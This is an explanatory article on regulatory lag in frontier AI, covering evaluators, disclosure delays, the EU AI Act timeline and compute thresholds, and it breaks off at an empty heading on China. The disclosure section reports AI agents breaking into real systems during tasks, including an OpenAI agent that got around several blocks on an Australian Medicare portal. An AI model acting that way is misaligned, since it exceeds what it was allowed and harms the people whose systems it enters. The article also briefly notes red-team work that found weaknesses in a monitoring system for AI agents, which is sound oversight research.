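# Regulatory lag in frontier AI and the gradual introduction of quality-assurance bodies

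## Regulatory lag and the bodies that could review AI in the meantime

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology gaining a capability that calls for rules and those rules coming into force. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn of 2026. Some lawmakers define the frontier by the computing power used in training, others by the developer's revenue or by test scores. Some proposals would have outside experts check these models until legislation arrives, and would make the checks compulsory later. Interim review means such checking before any regulator has the legal power to require it or to act on the result.

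Part of the lag comes from public debate, which cannot begin until people hear of a capability. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that early in a technology's development, sometimes only its developers know what it may lead to. The rest comes from the time legislatures and agencies need to draft, pass and apply a law, even after debate has begun. Technology outrunning the law is usually called the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives an example in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Around 2006, he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it.

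The two delays can end at different times. About three in four Californians said in a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026 that the government should require tests of advanced AI models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. But in September a California congressman was still calling for a committee vote on the Frontier Act, a federal bill that would write such tests into law. Answering a survey is not much of a debate, though, and few respondents can have known what a test of a frontier model involves.

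### The Collingridge dilemma

Legislating early would shorten the lag, but David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, gave the classic account of why that is hard in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to prevent a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm and must still be able to change it, but these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

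Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the car, an example Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the problems are well known, but they are difficult to fix because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing the car means changing many others. Collingridge called the situation in 1908 the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn".

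Collingridge did not think better forecasting would resolve the dilemma. He advised preferring corrigible decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument, which also covered keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic.

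Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can work out how much to spend on it in the early days of a technology. Someone who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have put a price on monitoring it either. Some mistakes will also turn out to be too small or too rare to justify the expense. Croy therefore rejects the choice between knowing nothing and knowing too late. He argues that prediction is a matter of degree, since forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the effects of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about those of the petrol car. The practical task is to find out how reliable such forecasts are, and to keep some easily corrected options among those under development.

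Frontier AI falls somewhere between Croy's extremes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on assessing AI policy, applies the dilemma to AI and cites the legal scholar G'sell's observation that many risks of generative AI came to light only after companies had deployed it widely. Testing before release gives some foresight, though it is incomplete. A voluntary testing scheme is also fairly corrigible in Collingridge's sense, since nobody has to repeal a statute to drop a bad test. This is a good argument for interim review, but the problem of control remains. While reviewers gain experience, other businesses keep building on the models, and a rule that would have been easy to impose at the start gets harder to impose every year.

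### Hard law, soft law and the terms of oversight

Hard law means laws and regulations, which a state can enforce directly. Federal safety standards for cars are an example. Soft law covers measures that create real obligations without direct legal force, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards. Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in the top journals must show that they followed agreed research standards.

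Governments like soft law because it is quicker to write and easier to abandon than binding law. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled a database of 634 AI soft-law programmes and found that governments had set up more of them than any other type of body had. About two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Marchant found that programmes were more effective when they were seen as legitimate and had a credible indirect means of enforcement, such as a journal refusing to publish papers that don't comply. He concedes that AI is a harder case than most. Companies will follow a guideline that makes their products work with other companies' products or improves their reputation, but it is harder to get them to follow one that cuts into profits.

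The checks take two forms, model evaluations and audits, though people use the terms loosely. A model evaluation tests what a model can do and whether it might take actions that nobody intended. METR, a research nonprofit, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. An audit also examines the developer, including its procedures, safeguards and claims about risk. METR has done work close to this, according to its *Updates* page. It published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and one of its employees spent three weeks with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also wants auditors to examine the incentives inside AI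 companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

Any organisation outside the developer that does either job is a quality-assurance body. Other institutions write the rules or enforce them, and they differ mainly in how much they can compel:

- A standards body writes technical specifications that others can test against, and usually cannot impose them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, does some of this for AI. Its AI consortium prepares early drafts of standards for private-sector standard-setters to take up, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports.
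- A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes rules for the firms in an industry and punishes members that break them. The industry pays for it and a government agency usually supervises it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokers.
- A private verifier is a non-government auditor with state approval to check AI systems. California passed a law in September 2026 that establishes standards for such auditors, under the name of independent verification organizations.
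- A statutory regulator is a public agency whose power to set and enforce rules comes from legislation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls, publishes what happens to the dummies and prescribes national safety standards; ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with the largely voluntary arrangements for AI.

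### The reviewers that already exist

Private and public organisations outside the AI companies already test frontier models. METR, a private organisation, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations pay for most of its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research, a private organisation based in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers and users.

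The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and advises other parts of the British state. It has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it has real influence across government and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have listed vulnerabilities it found in their models.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits within NIST. Developers voluntarily give it access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can test the models' underlying capabilities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The Biden administration set the centre up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration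 renamed it CAISI in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains small, with a yearly allocation of $10 million according to ABC News, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

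None of these four can block a release. Transformer notes that neither AI companies nor the federal government has any legal obligation to heed CAISI. The private organisations depend on developers for access to unreleased models. A reviewer without legal power can still shorten the delay in public debate by publishing its findings. In June 2026, however, administration officials told CAISI to stop issuing assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Five months later, CAISI had not resumed issuing them.

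The US government can block or delay frontier models. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The officials who can stop a model are therefore not the ones who test it, and the public cannot read the terms on which they use that power.

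### Gradual introduction and the dispute over authority

Gradual introduction is meant to establish outside review of AI models in three steps. First, developers submit their models voluntarily. Reviewers then learn from experience which tests give useful warning and settle on reliable methods. Finally, a legislature makes review by those methods mandatory. A statutory regulator may then take over the work, or the existing reviewers may continue with legal backing.

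Voluntary review is already under way. By May 2026 five leading US developers had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. It is less certain how long such cooperation will last. Marchant observes that companies often accept soft law to head off formal regulation, which could cost them more and constrain them further. If he is right, voluntary review works best while a legal duty is a credible prospect, and a government that rules out legislation weakens it. Soft law can also gain force without legislation. Marchant explains in his Carnegie Council essay that courts can hold a company liable for damage that resulted from ignoring its industry's well-established principles, and insurers can refuse to cover a company that does not follow them.

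The main dispute is over who should hold the authority, and when. The heads of three leading developers all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in the summer of 2026, but they would give final authority to different institutions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours an industry-funded body like FINRA whose voluntary reviews could later become compulsory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics of all these proposals fear capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees, and they expect certification to be much harder for start-ups than for large companies.

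Choosing who reviews AI still leaves open when review should begin. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would require frontier developers to have a licensed private auditor, but not to carry out the auditor's recommendations. It would create a legal duty early and leave the review in private hands. Collingridge's trade-off still applies to the timing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, restates it for AI, saying that acting early is easy but uncertain, while waiting makes the risks clearer but harder to deal with.

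## Why public debate trails what AI companies know

Lawmakers need to know what the newest models can do before they can weigh acting early against waiting, and that knowledge starts inside a handful of companies. It usually reaches lawmakers through a long series of steps. A model gains a capability in training or internal use. The company notices and decides what to disclose, outside researchers test the model, journalists write about it, voters form a view and politicians respond. Each step takes time, and some distort the information.

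Companies sometimes announce a capability early. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, only to a vetted group of partners working on cyber defence. The public could then hear about the capability, but few researchers outside the group could check it.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

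Incidents are easier to date than the moment a model gains a capability, so they give a better measure of how slowly information leaves a company. On 18 June, US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files. Australians learned of this 97 days later, on 23 September, when their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it to reporters in New York.

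Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case, including the delay, from government emails and text messages. For up to 55 days, OpenAI had no record of the incident. Its security team had logged it by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports on the case, OpenAI was reviewing those runs because its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. Without that attack, the Medicare breach could have gone unnoticed for longer.

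Another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but concedes it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The last 13 days of the delay were on the Australian government's side. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

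A strict duty to report incidents would therefore have shortened only the middle part of the delay. Better monitoring could have saved nearly twice as much time, because a company cannot report an incident until it notices it. The agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so outside researchers had no chance to find the problem first. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor working inside the company) might have had that chance.

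Services Australia, the victim of the breach, was not in a hurry to publish either. Its security chief wrote in an email that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The emails became public on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

Two other sets of break-ins took about as long to be disclosed. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test, which was confirmed in September. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, dates the Gemini break-ins to May and says they are considered the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems. But the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins was in April. Mistakes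 about the order of events are easy to make when companies disclose them months late.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June (US date) | 23 September | 97 |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | April onwards | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Gemini in three companies' systems | May | September | 93 to 152 |
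| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July | 3 to 5 |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the exception because it disclosed the attack itself. It could report a break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's part became public only in late July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The table's four cases are too few for an average, and they leave out incidents that nobody has disclosed yet, so the longest delays are missing.

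By September OpenAI had set itself a timetable for publishing incidents. It would publish those ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to news reports that an Australian official quoted in one of the emails. If the twelve business days had started on 12 August, they would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the timetable does not shorten the weeks before a company notices an incident.

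### The age of the models in published research

Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it, but careful research is slow. A randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models.

The best measurements of this delay come from medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. For each paper that named a model, they measured the time from the model's release to the paper's publication, using the newest model if the paper named several. The average rose from about four months at the start of the period to eighteen at the end. Some increase was inevitable, since a discontinued model gets three months older every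 quarter. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the ageing that would have occurred if they had kept using the same mix of models.

The most rigorous studies tested the oldest models. The median randomised trial covered a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). AIPI cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows eightfold in 21 months.

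Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the pace of research. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped updating it, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the models in trials were no older than those in other studies. Slow research could also explain the first finding, however, which weakens their argument. They report that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, so a team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was an obvious choice, would count as having studied a discontinued family by the time its results appeared. The age comparison also rests on just 22 trials of families still in development. They suggest designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model partway through, which makes sense under either explanation.

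Age is an imperfect measure, because companies release weak and strong models at the same time. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the difference in capability instead. They used an AI model to extract data from 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields, and checked a sample by hand. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest available at the time, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

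The size of this gap is uncertain. Fewer than one in five of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may be more careful about choosing models, so the true figure for the whole literature could be higher. Under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried, the typical paper was still behind the frontier.

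Readers can easily miss that a result concerns an old or weak model. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the abstracts on models with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, only 2.2% mentioned whether it was on. To illustrate how much such details matter, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a score of 80.8% on a software-engineering benchmark would fall to about 10% with an older model, fewer tools and simpler instructions. Most of the steps in this calculation are estimates, and the measured ones also involve a change of model, so the exact figure means little. But a newspaper that reports "AI fails at diagnosis" based on a test of an old or weak model would badly mislead its readers about the best models.

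Neither audit included the tests for dangerous capabilities that METR and the government institutes run, often before release. Those tests cover current models, but they help public debate only if somebody publishes the results, and CAISI stopped issuing its assessments in June.

### What the public knows and wants

Even specialists struggle to keep up with AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. If experts are behind, voters are unlikely to have an accurate picture.

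Voters nevertheless wanted rules before they heard about any of the break-ins. In an April 2026 survey of 500 California residents from an online panel (DHM Research, *CA Pulse*, 2026), over four in five supported each of three proposed AI rules (Sektnan, *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff*, 2026). They were split on whether the state or the national government should set such rules. In a June poll by the advocacy group AIPI, voters favored required over voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models by nearly three to one.

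*Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), for which YouGov polled 1,601 Californian adults between 27 June and 24 July 2025, found support for required safety tests. In the spring 2026 edition, about three in four respondents supported such tests, according to Jefferson Public Radio, which gives neither the sample nor the wording of the question. The polls' questions and samples differ too much to show a trend, but all the polls found support for rules, and all finished before the first disclosure in July 2026.

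Americans also doubt the institutions that would have to act. In mid-May, YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults for CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), and two-thirds said government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use. In September, it surveyed another 2,051 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Few thought companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. Respondents wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop, mainly because they thought the United States had to compete with China.

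These polls don't show how much people know about AI. CBS News has asked respondents how well they understand it, and younger people rate their understanding more highly, but such ratings measure confidence. The polls show that people want someone to test models, but not what they think the tests should look for.

California's public consultation gives some idea of what people want from AI policy. The state opened it to every resident in May 2026, so participants were self-selected and do not represent Californians as a whole. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a press release from the governor's office, lists the ideas with the strongest support: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant asked for bias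 tests before release. A reviewer could do METR's kind of work on loss of control well without addressing many of these concerns.

### Whether attention follows incidents

According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), communication researchers traditionally hold that the news media set the public agenda, and studies have found that coverage influences opinion. On this view, an accident leads to alarming coverage, the coverage worries the public, and politicians respond by passing a law.

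An informal analysis of news coverage of AI and nuclear energy between 2015 and 2025 gives this account little support in the case of AI. It combined a global news database with Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, regulatory events concerning AI rose from 0.15 to one a month, although no disaster had occurred and coverage of AI was unusually favourable. Public searches predicted favourable coverage, but coverage did not predict searches. A popular product can therefore prompt governments to act without an accident, though the analysis could not determine whether attention causes regulation or both rise as the technology improves.

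Search data also miss the few readers who matter most to legislation, so press coverage can change what a government does without increasing searches. In the Medicare case, an official in a minister's office learned from news reports that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be next.

Incidents did influence the public debate in September 2026. On the day he announced the breach, Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and promised a taskforce. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council the same day. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month calling for standards for independent evaluators.

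The law moved more slowly. Information Age expects the incident to strengthen the Australian government's case for an AI safety law, but the law would come in 2027. Alongside its September law on private verifiers, California created a register of evaluators, but Governor Gavin Newsom left a group of experts to consider whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that lawmakers' support for testing had been growing for several years before the incidents. Politicians may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to evidence. In an opinion column, *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, Walters (2026) points out that California's politicians want tougher rules for AI while relying on proceeds from AI stocks to support the state budget.

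Faster debate is not always better informed. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low-impact and told the minister in a briefing that it had no regulatory implications. Five days later, Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". Both reactions were reasonable. Services Australia was judging what the agent had taken, and had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Albanese was more troubled that the agent had found a way around several blocks.

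This evidence does not fully support the fear that models will act on their own to harm people. The Medicare agent broke into a government system while looking for spending data, and nothing suggests that it meant to hurt anyone. A law that dealt only with malicious models would not address the more ordinary failure in this case, which was that OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice its agent's break-in.

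## Why formal rules take years

Formal AI rules take years to make and put into effect. Officials recognise a problem and propose a rule, legislators negotiate and pass it, and experts write technical standards. Then companies' duties begin and a regulator starts to enforce them. AI models keep improving throughout. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, describes this pacing problem in *The Value of Waiting* (2025) as technology sprinting while social and legal frameworks walk behind.

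### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Union's AI Act shows how the stages add up. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* begins in October 2020, when EU leaders asked the European Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, took until 6 December 2022 to agree on its position. The European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023 (by 499 votes to 28, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Historic Timeline*). The two sides reached a deal that December after three days of talks.

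The technology changed while they were bargaining. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council settled its position. The Commission's draft had sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as hiring or policing, but ChatGPT has no single use. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that many regulatory tools rest on assumptions about predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applicants, and that some of these fail for generative AI because it is general and adaptable. The negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws* reports that a dispute over those rules threatened the talks at the last minute.

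The European Parliament approved the final text of the EU AI Act on 13 March 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024). The act entered into force that August, but its duties start in phases, which the law firm CMS sets out in its summary. In July 2026 the EU postponed the phase for high-risk systems.

| Stage | Milestone | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | EU leaders ask for a definition of high-risk AI | 1–2 October 2020 | 7 before |
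| Proposal | Commission presents its draft | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Bargaining | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Passage | Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Start of duties | Bans on prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Start of duties | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Enforcement | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
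| Technical standards | First standard takes legal effect | 14 October 2026 | 66 |
| Start of duties | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Start of duties | High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

Developers of general-purpose models therefore had no duties under the act until 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not fine them for another year. That was quick for a subject missing from the original draft, because negotiators could add it to a bill already in progress instead of starting a new one.

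### How late standards postponed the high-risk rules

A harmonised standard describes in technical terms how to meet a legal requirement. For example, the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI to have a quality management system, and a standard sets out what that system should contain. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that do are legally presumed to comply, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator.

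The Commission ordered the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, and gave CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, until April 2025 to deliver them. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when makers of high-risk systems were supposed to start complying. The secretariat of the committee drafting the standards explained the delay to national officials in a presentation, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and participants from more than 20 countries had to agree on them. Many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, adds that members argued over working methods and the rules for taking part.

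In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on any draft that did well in public consultation and leave the comments it received for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also set up a small group to finish the most delayed drafts. CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because nobody elects the people who write standards, and broad agreement gives their work much of its legitimacy.

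The standards fell behind schedule despite the shortcuts. By January 2026, several were unlikely to arrive before April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The Commission was also late with its own guidance on high-risk systems. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, telling a parliamentary committee that the standards "are not ready".

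By then the Commission had proposed a postponement, in November 2025. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun, according to the National Law Review. CEN and CENELEC had adopted their first standard, on quality management, on 12 July, but it took legal effect only on 14 October, after the Commission had approved it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. So on the original start date, companies would have had no standard that gave them legal protection.

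In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the postponement, lawmakers blamed the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports another explanation, that the Trump administration had pressed the EU to loosen its rules on large American AI companies. The standards had missed their first deadline months before the Commission proposed the postponement, so some delay was likely even without American pressure, though that pressure may have made it easier to agree on.

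The postponement left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Developers of these models could use a code of practice, so the duties did not have to wait for standards from CEN and CENELEC.

### What models gain while a bill is pending

SB 813, California's law on private verifiers, moved much faster than the AI Act. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, the bill's sponsor introduced it on 21 February 2025, and the state senate passed it eleven months later by 31 votes to 7. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026, about 18.5 months after its introduction.

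METR's time horizon is one way to picture how much AI changes in 18.5 months. It measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the model succeeding half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, although it may need only minutes for each.

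If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay / doubling time)

The time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the recent doubling time at around four months. SB 813 took 18.5 months from introduction to signing. In that time, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about 25 hours if it doubled every four months, or about six hours if it doubled every seven.

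Even after the signature, California's Government Operations Agency still has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). That is a little over 34 months after the bill was introduced. If growth continued at the same rates until then, the factors would be about 380 and 30.

These numbers illustrate the pace of change, but they do not measure risk. A model that can do tasks 25 times as long is not 25 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on which tasks it can do, who has access and how good the safeguards are. Models also still fail half their attempts at tasks as long as their horizon, which matters a lot in some uses and little in others, such as break-in attempts that an attacker can repeat. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can properly check the larger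 predictions. Better models also do not make every law out of date. A rule on how to choose auditors might work equally well for a model with a 25-hour horizon, but a rule that lists specific tests probably would not.

### What makes rule-making slow

Governments need people who understand frontier models but struggle to pay them enough. The standard US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The standards committee attracted plenty of experts, but few people both understand AI and know how to write a standard, so those who understood AI often had to learn how to write one.

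Procedure takes time even when politicians agree. The EU's postponement was urgent and amended an existing law, but it still took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission had to send its draft to the national parliaments, while the EU's data protection authorities and two advisory committees gave opinions. Parliament and the Council each had to settle a position before they could negotiate. US agencies face a similar burden when they write binding rules. They usually have to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones, or a court may strike the rule down. These steps let people catch mistakes before a rule binds anyone, so removing them would save time but make the rules somewhat worse.

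Deciding who should be in charge also causes delay. California legislators changed their minds about this repeatedly while drafting SB 813, as the earlier versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Under the first version, the attorney general would have approved the private bodies. Later drafts gave the work to a new state commission, and one allowed for a different commission if another bill passed. The final law gave it to the existing Government Operations Agency. In Europe, the AI Act relies partly on national authorities, which many governments were slow to set up. In the United States, the states and the federal government also both claim authority over AI. State legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024 (Neuillé, *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, 2025), so a company that dislikes one state's bill can argue that Congress should act instead.

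Lobbying becomes more effective as an industry grows. Callander (2024), a political economist, observes that a new technology's firms gain political stature along with market share, until the industry is an interest group able to shape its own regulation. This worsens the control problem in Collingridge's dilemma, because the industry becomes better able to resist change as the technology becomes harder to change. But companies do not always lobby for delay. Rinehart points out that they often want a single federal law, since complying with it is cheaper than dealing with many state laws and lawsuits. Campaigners also lobby, and digital rights groups that had worked hard for the AI Act objected loudly when the Commission proposed to reopen it.

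Even without these constraints, lawmakers would find it hard to decide when to act, because AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma." If governments act before the evidence is in, they may commit to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

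Waiting for evidence is also less useful when the evidence concerns models that companies have already replaced, as it does in the randomised trials in medicine. Such evidence still helps where newer models share the older ones' weaknesses, but it reveals little about capabilities that only the newer models have.

### How fixed thresholds age

Lawmakers often define the frontier by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is useful because developers can estimate it before training begins. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10^26.

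A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep increasing their training compute. When EU negotiators chose 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute behind frontier models grows four to five times a year. At a fourfold rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months (log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years). Choosing 10^26 instead of 10^25 therefore gives lawmakers only about 20 more months, little more than the time SB 813 took to reach the governor's desk.

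A threshold also begins to miss models it was meant to cover. Developers learn to get the same performance from less training, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that required 10^26 operations when a law passed would require about an eighth of that two years later, so a model with that capability could fall well below the threshold. Companies can also improve a finished model by running it longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

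Raising the number would solve the first problem but worsen the second. A better approach is to let someone revise the definition without passing a new law. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a faster procedure, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update its definitions. Both arrangements depend on officials knowing what the newest models can do, so they face the same problem of expertise.

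### China's interim rules

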